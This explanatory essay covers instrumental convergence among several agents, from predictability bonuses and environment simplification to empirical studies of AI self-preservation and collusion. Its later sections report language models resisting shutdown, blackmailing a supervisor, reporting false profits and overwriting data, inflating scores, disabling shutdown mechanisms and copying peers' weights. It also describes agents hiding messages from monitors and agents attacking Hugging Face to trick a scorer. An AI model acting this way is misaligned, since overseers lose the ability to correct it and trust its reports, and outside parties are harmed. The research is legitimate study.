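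Ma and colleagues also tried a bonus based only on the agent's forecast of its own observations, and another that rewarded the agent for surprising its opponents. They compared these with the task reward alone and with two curiosity bonuses, which reward prediction errors. The table gives the average reward over five training runs.

| Task | Task reward only | Better of two curiosity bonuses | Match own forecast | Match teammates' forecasts | Surprise opponents |
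|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents cover three goals | 139.1 | 133.9 | 155.9 | 141.0 | – |
| The same with four agents of two sizes and speeds | 284.4 | 286.2 | 292.3 | 311.7 | – |
| Reach a goal without revealing it | 93.6 | 85.3 | 69.9 | 101.7 | 92.2 |
| Escape from predators | −4.7 | −3.6 | −7.6 | −7.7 | −2.5 |
| Keep opponents away from a goal | 4.6 | 11.9 | 12.8 | 3.0 | 19.5 |
| Score at football | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

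Both predictability bonuses beat all the alternatives in the two cooperative tasks. When Ma and colleagues started the agents equally far from every goal, agents without a bonus headed for the same goal, while agents with a bonus divided the goals between them. Surprising opponents worked best in three of the four competitive tasks, as expected in games where a player loses whatever its opponent gains by predicting it.

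Several of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In the first task, matching teammates' forecasts raised the average by 2 points, with standard errors of 8 and 14. The advantage also shrank or disappeared in some larger groups. With six agents of mixed size and speed, a curiosity bonus scored 703 and the best predictability bonus scored 647. When four agents had to escape from four predators, those that matched their own forecasts scored best, at −9, and those that surprised their opponents scored −21.

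Because the model is given the action the agent chose, the bonus rewards actions with foreseeable consequences, whether or not a teammate would have foreseen the action. This is slightly different from rewarding conformity. Ma and colleagues also note that predictability does not make an agent's goals easy to infer, and that their tasks required little exploration. They expect a search-and-rescue team, for example, to need curiosity for the search and predictability for the rescue.

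### Simplifying the surroundings by force

An agent can also make its surroundings more predictable by simplifying them. Sotala (2016) proposed this in *Simplifying the environment* as a new convergent instrumental goal, because a world with fewer interacting parts takes less computation to navigate. For example, people put up buildings to keep out the weather, and programmers hide complicated code behind simple commands. Sotala credits a similar idea to Hammond, Converse and Grass, who wrote in 1995 about agents that stabilize their environments. People who always keep their drinking glasses in the same cupboard, for instance, don't have to look for them.

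Some of Sotala's examples are weak evidence. People buy insurance partly to avoid large unpredictable losses, but a reader pointed out that ordinary risk aversion explains this equally well. Sotala also suggested that the Go program AlphaGo gave up points to make positions easier to compute, but he had no source he could formally cite.

He allowed an exception for agents that handle complexity better than their rivals. A losing Go player may complicate the position, hoping the opponent will make a mistake. Destroying things to simplify the surroundings can also make them harder to predict. An AI that wrecked human society would lose much of the benefit of existing research on that society and face a world nobody had studied.

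Experiments with learning agents show both gentle and violent ways to reduce surprise. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents more for states that resembled those they had already met in the same run. Without any reward for the task itself, the agents learned to keep the board clear in Tetris, shoot enemies in the video game Doom and escape from pursuers in a maze. In the maze, an agent had to accept more surprise at first to reach a room its pursuers couldn't enter.

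*Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang et al., 2021) compares three versions of the goal in a world with two rooms, one empty and one containing two moving particles. An agent can stop a particle by tagging it.

- An agent rewarded for unsurprising observations often hid in the empty room.
- An agent rewarded for information about the particles found them and watched them, but let them move.
- An agent rewarded for keeping its beliefs about the whole world concentrated on a few states found the particles and stopped them.

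Rhinehart and colleagues illustrate the last kind of agent with one that finds a wandering goat and builds a fence around it. They preferred this goal because they wanted agents to gain control of their environments. Watching the goat and fencing it in both make it easier to predict, but the difference matters a great deal to the goat. The far-sighted AI agent that blocked the exit in the maze experiments by Harris and simonsdsuo had a different objective, but it affected the other agent in much the same way as the fence affects the goat.

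### When conforming is cheaper

Which method an agent uses depends partly on its strength. Suppose two robots share a warehouse, and one of them will lose 4 hours of work this month because it can't foresee where the other will go. If it keeps to the routes the other expects, the other remains predictable, but the longer routes take 2 extra hours. It could also try to shut the other in a side room. The attempt takes 1 hour, and failure would lose it another 6. If it is s times as strong as the other and succeeds with probability s/(s + 1), its average loss from an attempt is

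1 + 6/(s + 1)

Against an equally strong robot, this comes to 4 hours, no better than doing nothing. The loss is smaller than the 2 hours lost by conforming only if the robot is more than five times as strong as the other. If the other robot's expectations become more demanding, so that conforming takes 3 hours, the robot only has to be more than twice as strong.

The result changes again if the other robot is useful. Suppose that, while free, it does work that saves the first robot 1 hour a month. Shutting it in would forfeit that hour, so the average loss from an attempt would be 2 + 5/(s + 1), and conforming would be a smaller loss at any strength. As with trade, a strong agent has more reason to leave others free if it depends on them for something.

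Strength can also determine who conforms to whom. Theriault and colleagues describe a colony of pigtail macaques in which a monkey learned from past fights that it would probably lose to a stronger one. It then bared its teeth to signal submission and gave up whatever the stronger monkey wanted. Both avoided the risk of a fight and knew what to expect, but the stronger one got the food.

### Is predictability more basic than power?

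The best-known objection to active inference is that an agent trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, empty, unchanging room and never leave. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith makes this argument in a passage quoted in a review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* replies that surprise depends on the agent's model, so an animal whose model includes an aversion to hunger and thirst would find being stuck in a dark room very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes a similar reply, but adds that a bat might stay in the room.

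The reply works only because of the organ restorer's preferences. If they gave darkness a probability of 7/8 and each of the other observations 1/16, the cellar would score about 0.2 and the church 3, so she would stay in the cellar. If she had no preference among the three observations, she would go to the church once for the information. After trying the organ, she would have nothing left to learn there, and the church and the cellar would score the same.

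This flexibility lets the theory accommodate almost any behavior. Any reward R(o) that an agent might attach to its observations can be turned into preferences by setting P(o) to 2 to the power R(o), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then log P(o) equals R(o) minus a constant, so the pragmatic part of the formula ranks plans exactly as expected reward does. The organ restorer's original preferences are the same as a reward of 1 for a playing organ and 0 for anything else. *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) calls the agent's preferences the key component that defines its behavior.

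Expected utility theory is flexible in the same way, since we can describe any consistent set of choices as maximizing some utility function. A researcher can still test either theory by fixing the preferences in advance and seeing what follows. But this flexibility undermines the claim that predictability is more basic than power. If being predictable includes matching the agent's preferences, the definition already includes the agent's final goals, and the agent has the usual reasons to seek power to achieve them. If predictability means only low uncertainty, the claim has more content, but then an agent can do well by hiding in an empty room.

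Low uncertainty also isn't enough for most final goals. A prisoner who spends every day in the same cell can predict his surroundings very well but can do little with them. Despite this predictability, his empowerment is close to zero, because empowerment is high only if an agent's different actions reliably lead to different results.

Power in this sense therefore requires some predictability, but an agent without power can still have predictable surroundings. This makes predictability the more basic condition for pursuing goals, though agents would not necessarily be content with it alone. Both macaques can foresee how a dispute over food will end, but the stronger one is better placed to achieve almost any final goal that food would serve.

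## Self-preservation and goal preservation among several agents

An agent that dies can do nothing more for its goal, but others may carry on the work. If the organ restorer dies and a friend finishes the job, the church still gets its organ. Her survival helps the restoration only to the extent that she adds to what others would have done without her.

### What survival adds

How much an agent's survival helps its goal depends on what would happen without the agent. Suppose the goal succeeds with probability 0.9 if the agent survives and 0.85 if a successor with the same goal replaces it. Survival then raises the probability of success by 0.05. If there is no successor and the goal succeeds only 10% of the time without the agent, survival raises the probability by 0.8, or 16 times as much. If a successor would succeed with probability 0.95, the agent's survival lowers the probability by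 0.05, so the agent should step aside.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that rests on the same comparison. Thornley's agent can leave its off switch alone, make it less likely that someone will press the switch, or press the switch itself. Under six assumptions about its preferences, the agent makes a press less likely if it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, and presses the switch if it prefers what it expects to happen after shutdown, including whatever a successor would do.

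One of the six assumptions is that the agent doesn't mind having tampered with the switch. Thorstad's example of his dog suggests how an agent might not fit this assumption. The dog wants to eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. An agent could likewise prefer to stay on, but prefer to shut down once someone asks. In Thornley's set-up, tampering changes only the chance that the switch is pressed, but among other agents it can do more harm, because a partner who notices may stop trusting the agent.

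The calculation so far assumes that the agent knows what its successor wants. Let t be the probability that the successor shares its goal, and suppose that a successor with some other goal is no better than none. Survival is then worth

0.9 − [0.85t + 0.1(1 − t)] = 0.8 − 0.75t

At t = 1 this is 0.05, but at t = 0.9 it is 0.125. If resisting replacement would lower the chance of success by 0.1, the agent should resist whenever t is below about 0.93, so a small doubt about the successor is enough to restore the incentive.

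The same doubt can divide two agents with identical goals, a case that Harris and simonsdsuo's model leaves out. A reader of their work feared that two agents that want exactly the same house, but can't see how each other works, would end up fighting over the means to protect themselves.

A simple calculation suggests that two agents with the same plan may still guard against each other if neither is sure of the other's plan. Suppose they build the right house with probability 0.9 if neither guards itself, and each agent that guards itself lowers this by 0.1. Each believes with probability t that the other shares its plan. An agent with a different plan will remove an unguarded partner, which leaves a 10% chance of the right house, but it can do nothing to a guarded one. Guarding therefore lowers the probability of success by 0.1 if the other agent shares the plan and raises it by 0.7 if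 it doesn't, so each agent guards itself if t is below 7/8. If two agents share a plan but are each only 80% sure of this, both will guard themselves. They then succeed with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9, which is a security dilemma even though their interests don't conflict.

### Threats and protection

Rivals also expose an agent to deliberate attack, in addition to accidents. If each of three rivals has an independent 10% chance of trying to destroy it, the chance of at least one attempt is about 27%. If every attempt succeeds against an undefended agent, a perfect defence is worth 0.27 × 0.8, or about 0.22, to an agent that nobody could replace, but only about 0.014 to one with a reliable successor. A lone agent would gain nothing from such a defence. If the rivals would destroy the successor too, the agent's survival is worth 0.8 again, as it would be without a successor.

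An agent can also deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. This works only if the means of retaliation would survive the attack, but the agent needn't hold them itself. An ally that is sure to retaliate may protect the agent as well as defences would, and may alarm other agents less.

Other agents can also do some of the work of keeping an agent alive. A neighbour who relies on the organ restorer to pay half the van's insurance has a reason to call a doctor when she collapses. So whether the presence of other agents makes an agent more or less concerned with its own survival depends on whether they would replace it, attack it or need it.

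### When an agent would change its own goal

An agent's future self is a kind of successor, and if its goals change, it may no longer work toward the agent's present ones. For this reason, Omohundro and Bostrom both expected agents to preserve their goals. Both also described cases in which the presence of other agents gives an agent a reason to change its goals.

*The Basic AI Drives* describes an agent that wants to make its threats credible. It might add a term to its utility function that favours revenge even when revenge is harmful to itself, and then reveal the change to a rival. Suppose the rival could take something worth 5 to the agent, and retaliating would hurt the rival badly but lose the agent another 2. Once the theft has happened, the agent has no reason to retaliate, and a rival that knows this will go ahead. If the agent comes to value revenge at more than 2, it will retaliate,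 and a rival that can see this has reason to leave it alone. But if the theft happens anyway, the agent now loses 7 by the standards of its old goal. If the theft was otherwise certain, the change is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of theft to less than 5/7. Omohundro pointed out that the rival must also believe what the agent reveals.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argues that an agent may miss out on good deals if its partners can't trust it to do its part. It might therefore adopt honouring its earlier commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it has done so. Agents that could change their goals flexibly and openly could use this ability to enforce deals with one another. Bostrom adds that others may also have preferences about what an agent wants, which gives it a reason to satisfy or frustrate them.

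In both cases the agent changes its goal because doing so serves its current goal, so the reasoning behind goal preservation still holds. But an agent that has learned to value revenge has as much reason to protect that value as it had to protect its old ones, so it may go on wanting revenge after the rival has stopped being dangerous. Valuing promise-keeping is safer because it restricts the agent only when it has chosen to promise something. An agent that could fake either change convincingly would do even better by its old standards, which is the same problem that impostors pose for Gauthier's argument.

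### Language models that resist shutdown

Researchers have seen language models protect themselves in many experiments. A model might do so because survival helps it with its task, because it imitates the people and fictional machines in its training text, or because the prompt more or less asked it to.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive study of shutdown resistance. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model saw a message saying that the next use of the command would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for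 o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Three models stopped resisting shutdown when a team at Google DeepMind told them exactly how to allow it. They also stopped resisting when the team told them that a more capable system would replace them. An agent that cared only about results might welcome a more capable successor, but nothing suggested that this replacement would finish the maths problems. When the team moved the shutdown to the end of the task, the models complied every time.

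So these models were probably trying to finish their work under unclear instructions. This counts against the idea that they value survival for its own sake, but it fits instrumental convergence, which predicts that an agent will avoid shutdown in order to complete a task. The motive can be narrow enough for a user to remove with a one-sentence instruction, although Grok 4 often disobeyed that instruction. Thorstad adds that the models did no significant harm by carrying on, so we can't infer that they would resist when people urgently needed to stop them.

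A better-known test gave Claude 4 fictional emails from which it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers found that results like this came largely from prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without such language, models hardly ever schemed to save themselves.

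Other prompts state the threat outright. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models act as a company's financial manager and told them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. They ran each model five times on five years of accounts. All the reports were accurate for the first two years, which were profitable. For the last of the three loss-making years that followed, the models reported a false profit in 14 of the 20 runs, and in 9 runs they overwrote the raw data. Lying was an obvious way to keep the job, so it could well have been instrumental. But the profitable years are a poor comparison because the models had no losses to hide. Loss-making years without the threat of dismissal would be a better comparison.

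Lu and colleagues also gave 20 models 1,000 scenarios with a safe choice and a risky one that would preserve the model. In each scenario, the model had to write a thought for users to see and an "inner" thought that would stay hidden, making a choice in both. GPT-5-Chat made the risky choice in 0.9% of its visible thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones. The format may explain much of this gap, because asking for a secret thought beside a public one encourages a model to play a hypocrite. The researchers also found that risky choices correlated with an internal pattern associated with self-preservation, and that they could change the behaviour by adjusting this pattern. They suspect that models acquire such traits from human writing.

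### Judging one's own successor

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested how models treat a possible successor. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace its current AI system with one that scores up to 5 percentage points higher on standard tests. Each model judged every scenario twice, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of the candidate. A model showed self-preservation bias if it recommended keeping the current system when in that role, but recommended the replacement when in the role of the candidate.

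Of the 23 models, 13 did this in more than 40% of scenarios. The rates ran from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4. A model that chose by coin toss would score 25%, but it would vote against itself just as often, which the researchers saw very rarely. The bias was strongest when the candidate was less than 2 points better. In those cases, models in the old system's role cited switching costs and operational risks, which the same models dismissed when they were the candidate.

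Describing the successor as a continuation of the model reduced the bias, and describing the two as competitors increased it. An agent that cared about a goal would react this way, since it can expect a continuation of itself to share that goal. But an agent that was only playing a role would react the same way. Similarly, a lawyer who argued for whichever side hired her would score 100% on this test without any wish to survive, and she would have less to argue about if both sides were the same client.

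Longer reasoning also reduced the bias. In gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 69.8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at the highest. If the bias came from the models working out that survival was useful to them, more reasoning would probably have strengthened it. It seems more likely that the prompt suggested a role, which the models were less inclined to adopt when they reasoned more carefully.

### Protecting other models

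Kahn also describes experiments on what researchers call peer preservation. A team led by the computer scientist Dawn Song had one model evaluate another, or manage the files containing its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). If the first model did its job faithfully, a fictional company would shut the other down. Nobody asked the models to prevent this, but all seven sometimes did. They inflated scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the weights to another server. When the peer was one it had worked well with, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials.

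Knowing of a peer also affected how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31% of the time when it knew of a peer, and 1% of the time when it didn't. Some models apparently reasoned that the peer needed them. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, wrote that its peer would "lose its partner". But if the peer could have taken over a model's work, the model's own survival should have mattered less.

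*Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports an independent replication with five of the models and 50 runs in each condition. In most scenarios, models again protected peers more if they had cooperated well in the past. The rates were less stable. Those for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it ran Gemini 3 Flash again.

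The models are unlikely to have protected their peers out of loyalty to other AI systems or in the hope of later help. Good partners got more protection than bad ones, but bad partners got some too, and saving a peer did not help with the task of grading it. The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and the four models in this test protected people and AI systems to a similar extent. Song's team suggests other possible causes, including role-playing, patterns from training text, an idea of harm that safety training has made too broad, or a real motive to preserve others. Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour fits the overly broad idea of harm best, since it openly refused to take part, called the shutdown unethical and argued that its peer deserved an appeal.

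Unclear instructions explain these results less well than they explain the maths experiment. When Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, it nearly always acknowledged the conflict with its instructions in its written reasoning and gave a justification. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect peers more often but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often, so the models don't seem to converge on one argument with more reasoning.

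### Simulated societies with scarce resources

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language model agents in a grid world and gave them no goal. Agents used energy at every step and died when they ran out. They could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. When energy was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared without being told to. In larger simulations, with up to 60 agents, agents running on some models also occasionally attacked others.

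The most extreme test put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. Staying still used one unit per step, so killing the other would let an agent survive at most 20 more steps. In a second version, the prompt described the situation as a game.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared | Shared, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
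| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All these rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked five times under one prompt and once under the other. If the six attacks were spread at random across the twelve trials, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so even the largest effect of the game prompt may be due to chance.

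The agents had no task that surviving would help them complete, so it is hard to call the attacks instrumental. Masumori and Ikegami think that models absorb survival habits from their training text, and a world with energy, death and attacks resembles many stories and video games. But in the same world, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy away. If both behaviors are habits from text, further training must strongly influence which one a model displays.

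Masumori and Ikegami also gave agents the task of fetching treasure. On a safe route, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route led through lethal poison, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku went ahead only a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still always did. The researchers describe the refusals as agents abandoning their task to avoid death. However, the three models that always complied on the poison route got only about half as far as on the safe one, presumably because the poison killed them. If so, a model that cared only about the treasure would have stayed out of the poison too, since a dead agent can't bring any back.

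## Groups of AI agents as cooperators and as power-seekers

Agents that would each seek money, tools or information alone can also seek them together. The organ restorer and her neighbour might save up together for a second van, although neither cares about the other's goal. *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds*, an informal essay, extends this idea to large groups, arguing that as a group grows and its members' goals become more diverse, the subgoals useful to all of them become more general. On this view, a large enough group would pursue the same sort of means that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts for a single agent.

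### Why a diverse group might seek general means

Suppose a town is considering 102 projects. A hundred are specialised, such as a kennel or a workshop for organ pipes, and each resident has a 10% chance of finding any given one useful. The other two are a better road and a faster internet connection, and each resident has a 90% chance of finding each of them useful. The table shows how many projects we can expect everyone in a group to find useful, assuming these chances are independent.

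| People in the group | Specialised projects that suit everyone | General projects that suit everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.62 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 1.18 |
| 30 | Practically 0 | 0.08 |

Two people may well agree on a kennel, but five will almost certainly agree only on the road and the internet connection. Among thirty people, even these are unlikely to suit everyone, though the road would still attract about 27 of them and the kennel about 3. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for a large coalition within a group than for the whole group, and the essay allows for this.

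A group may also favor different means from those on Bostrom's list. It gains from better ways to communicate and organize, which are of little use to an agent on its own. It also has reason to prefer resources that its members can share without dividing them. For example, an administrator's password to a computer system they all use gives every member full access, however many members there are, whereas if they split a sum of money equally, each new member reduces everyone's share.

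The essay assumes that the members' goals do not conflict and that agents achieve more together than the sum of what they could achieve separately. To pursue a means that is useful to everyone, the members also seem to need to expect to meet again, be able to enforce an agreement, or care about one another's success. Suppose it would take 10 hours of work to get the password, and having it would save each of the twelve members 3 hours. The group would save 36 hours for 10 hours of work, but no member would gain by doing all the work alone, and each would do best if the others did it. States have the same problem when each leaves it to the others to balance against a conqueror.

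Members who dislike where the group is heading also have a reason to coordinate against it. For example, some residents might fear that a general fund for town projects would give its treasurer too much influence. The idea of such opposition comes from the comments on the essay, where someone replied that it is more fragile than the original dynamic, and that members caught up in that dynamic might have a reason to stop the objectors from organising.

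A reader of the essay pointed out that some convergent goals can be achieved by only one agent. For example, ruling alone would serve many final goals, but each agent wants to be the ruler itself. The reader suspected that people cooperate only because each of them can do so little alone. If so, agents will seek power together while they need one another, and may turn on one another after that.

### Language models in repeated games

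Researchers have tested how groups of language models behave when the rules fix what each can gain. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the weekly van example. Six began with 24 agents, two copies each of ten traditional strategies and two language models, one from Google and one from OpenAI. The researchers told the models the rules, the history of the match and the chance that each round would be the last, and asked them to maximize their total score. Each tournament had five phases. After each phase, copies of high-scoring strategies replaced copies of low-scoring ones.

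The table shows the results for the newer pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. In the last tournament listed, the researchers put a player that chose at random back into the population in every phase.

| Chance that each round is the last | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Copies of Gemini at the end | Copies of GPT-4o mini at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
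| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |
| 10%, with a random player | 84% | 87% | 3 | 2 |

When there is a 75% chance that each round is the last, even a threat of permanent retaliation is too weak to sustain cooperation. Gemini defected almost every time and took over two-thirds of the population. A version of tit for tat that begins by defecting took the rest. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had disappeared by the third phase. Once nearly all the remaining players began by defecting, though, both players in almost every match scored only 1 point a round, a third of what they could have scored by cooperating.

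No strategy took over when matches were longer. With a 10% chance of ending, the most successful entrant, a program that works out its opponent's likely strategy and plays the best response, grew from two copies to seven. With a 25% chance, the population did not change, partly because of rounding. A strategy with two copies had to score about 12% above the average to gain a third.

The seventh tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. It began with four copies each of the three language models and the program that infers strategies, plus four random players. The language models cooperated in 93% to 96% of their moves. All three survived, Gemini with six copies, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three. Players that could all retaliate therefore shared power, as they did in Axelrod's tournaments.

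Payne and Alloui-Cros see Gemini's changes of behavior as evidence of strategic reasoning, and its written explanations often mention the likely length of a match. But they ran each tournament only once, with small models that are now old. GPT-4o mini's tendency to cooperate is also not typical of later models, which nearly always defected in the single encounters that Tewolde and colleagues studied.

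The players had no common resource that they could use up or seize. In GovSim, an earlier simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit, so together they can take 50 tonnes a month forever, or 10 each. But each agent can catch more in the short run by exceeding its share. Even the best models of the time kept the fish alive in fewer than 54% of runs, and groups that could not talk to each other did worse. No agent gained control of the lake, and when a group failed, all its members lost their catch.

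Open-ended simulations give agents more ways to seek power but make the results harder to interpret. Concordia is a Google DeepMind software library for running role-playing games in which a game master, usually a language model, decides what happens. In one such simulation, twelve agents had cooperative jobs in a digital economy, such as managing public funds and detecting fraud. Within two steps, the story included tampered audit records and an attempt to steal access keys. In a second simulation, government agencies blocked one another by producing contradictory findings. Agents often discovered wrongdoing in these stories, but the game master may have invented it, so the simulations do not show that the agents themselves sought power.

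### Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes three ways groups of agents can go wrong. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, like the two friends who keep meeting at the bad café. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, like agents that empty a lake of fish because each wants a bigger catch. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate even though people wanted them to compete.

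Suppose two AI agents sell firewood for different owners. The price per load is 12 minus the total number of loads they sell, and the wood costs them nothing. At the Nash equilibrium, each sells 4 loads at a price of 4 and earns 16. If they agree to sell only 3 loads each, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18.

The agreement brings the two sellers a combined gain of 4 but costs buyers 14. The buyers' benefit, which is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, falls from 32 to 18.

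Each seller is tempted to cheat, because if one keeps to 3 loads, the other earns the most, 20.25, by selling 4.5. But if cheating would end the agreement for good, both do better by keeping to it as long as the chance of another round is at least 53%. Repeated dealings therefore sustain collusion just as they sustain cooperation over the van, and the agents that are best at one will often be good at the other.

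Neither agent disobeyed its owner, since both were trying to earn as much as they could. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic alignment drift" for cases where agents that each behave acceptably in isolation settle into collusion when they interact. The paper cites experiments in which language models divided up markets or reduced competition without being told to. It also warns that agents could hide messages to one another in prices or product descriptions that would look normal to a human monitor.

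An inspector who tests each agent separately will miss such a scheme. Pierucci and colleagues therefore propose rules for the whole group that specify what each agent may do, what monitors can observe and what penalties follow, so that obeying the rules becomes each agent's best response. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that researchers cannot treat agents' alignment with human values separately from the social setting in which the agents work.

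Cooperating agents have to find terms that suit them, and those terms can be good or bad for everyone else. If the firewood agents had agreed to share a delivery route, they might have lowered the price for their customers. A test that measures only how readily agents cooperate wouldn't distinguish that agreement from the one they made.

### The July 2026 incident

The largest known case of unauthorised cooperation among AI agents took place at OpenAI in July 2026. To test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, the company started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of such tasks. It meant each agent to work in isolation, but some worked together. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the case with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and reported the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,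 reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to parts of its systems and some private data.

The agents turned to one another largely because they were stuck. Some ExploitGym tasks are unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of the company's models had solved. Many agents had found how to get the right answer by cheating, but they thought an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

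METR had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could give several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
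| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. The agents were wrong about the scorer, which did not check how they had found their answers. OpenAI notes that the effort did not improve their scores.

### Did the agents converge on joint instrumental goals?

Much of this fits the crowds hypothesis. The agents looked for information, access and credentials, which they could share without any agent having less. They also kept improving how they communicated, inventing personal mailboxes, messages that told others to wait or let them veto a plan, and eventually digital signatures to prevent impersonation. OpenAI writes that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began seeking capabilities that might help the collective.

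The incident provides much less evidence that diversity made the group's subgoals more general. The agents had different tasks, but the tasks were all of one kind, and nearly all the agents wanted a pass from the same scorer, so information about that scorer was useful to everyone on the board and to almost no one else. In the town example, they would be closer to thirty organ restorers who agree on a workshop than to thirty strangers who agree on a road. A reader commenting on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* suggests a simple explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communication and influence over the evaluator helped it do so. This would be ordinary instrumental convergence, with many agents that each had the same reason to help.

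However, self-interest does not explain how willingly the agents helped each other. A selfish agent would have used the others' discoveries and left the work to them, but METR noticed no such free-riding and only a few explicit trades. Agents often shared results that didn't help with their own tasks. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of success, so that the others could learn from the outcome.

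Many of these volunteers believed they had little to lose. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of completing its own task, and an experiment would end its run but raise the chance of success of each of 300 other agents by one percentage point, or three extra successes on average. The agent will volunteer if it values another agent's success at more than 1/150 of its own. Slight concern for others is therefore enough, though a completely selfish agent would still refuse. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated at first, but others urged it on, and it decided that its own chance of success was probably close to zero.

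Such concern could come from training. OpenAI trains some of its models to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them, and it believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from this training. If so, the agents were already inclined to collaborate and needed only an opportunity. An agent trained differently might have seen the same messages and kept to its own task.

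The agents also dealt with their own deaths much as the earlier calculation about successors would suggest. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agent that started the board passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. The second agent became the group's most important organiser.

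### Leadership and restraint within the group

METR estimates that this organiser sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. Its share of assignments fell from nearly 20% on 9 July to about 5% two days later, as other coordinators became active. There is no sign that the coordinators could force other agents to obey them. Their influence depended on the other agents' considerable willingness to accept assignments.

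The agents also interfered with one another. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's programs were blocking another group's work and that the agent had ignored requests to pause. METR describes an agent that invited objections to a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead. These are cases of miscoordination among agents that were, overall, colluding against the people testing them.

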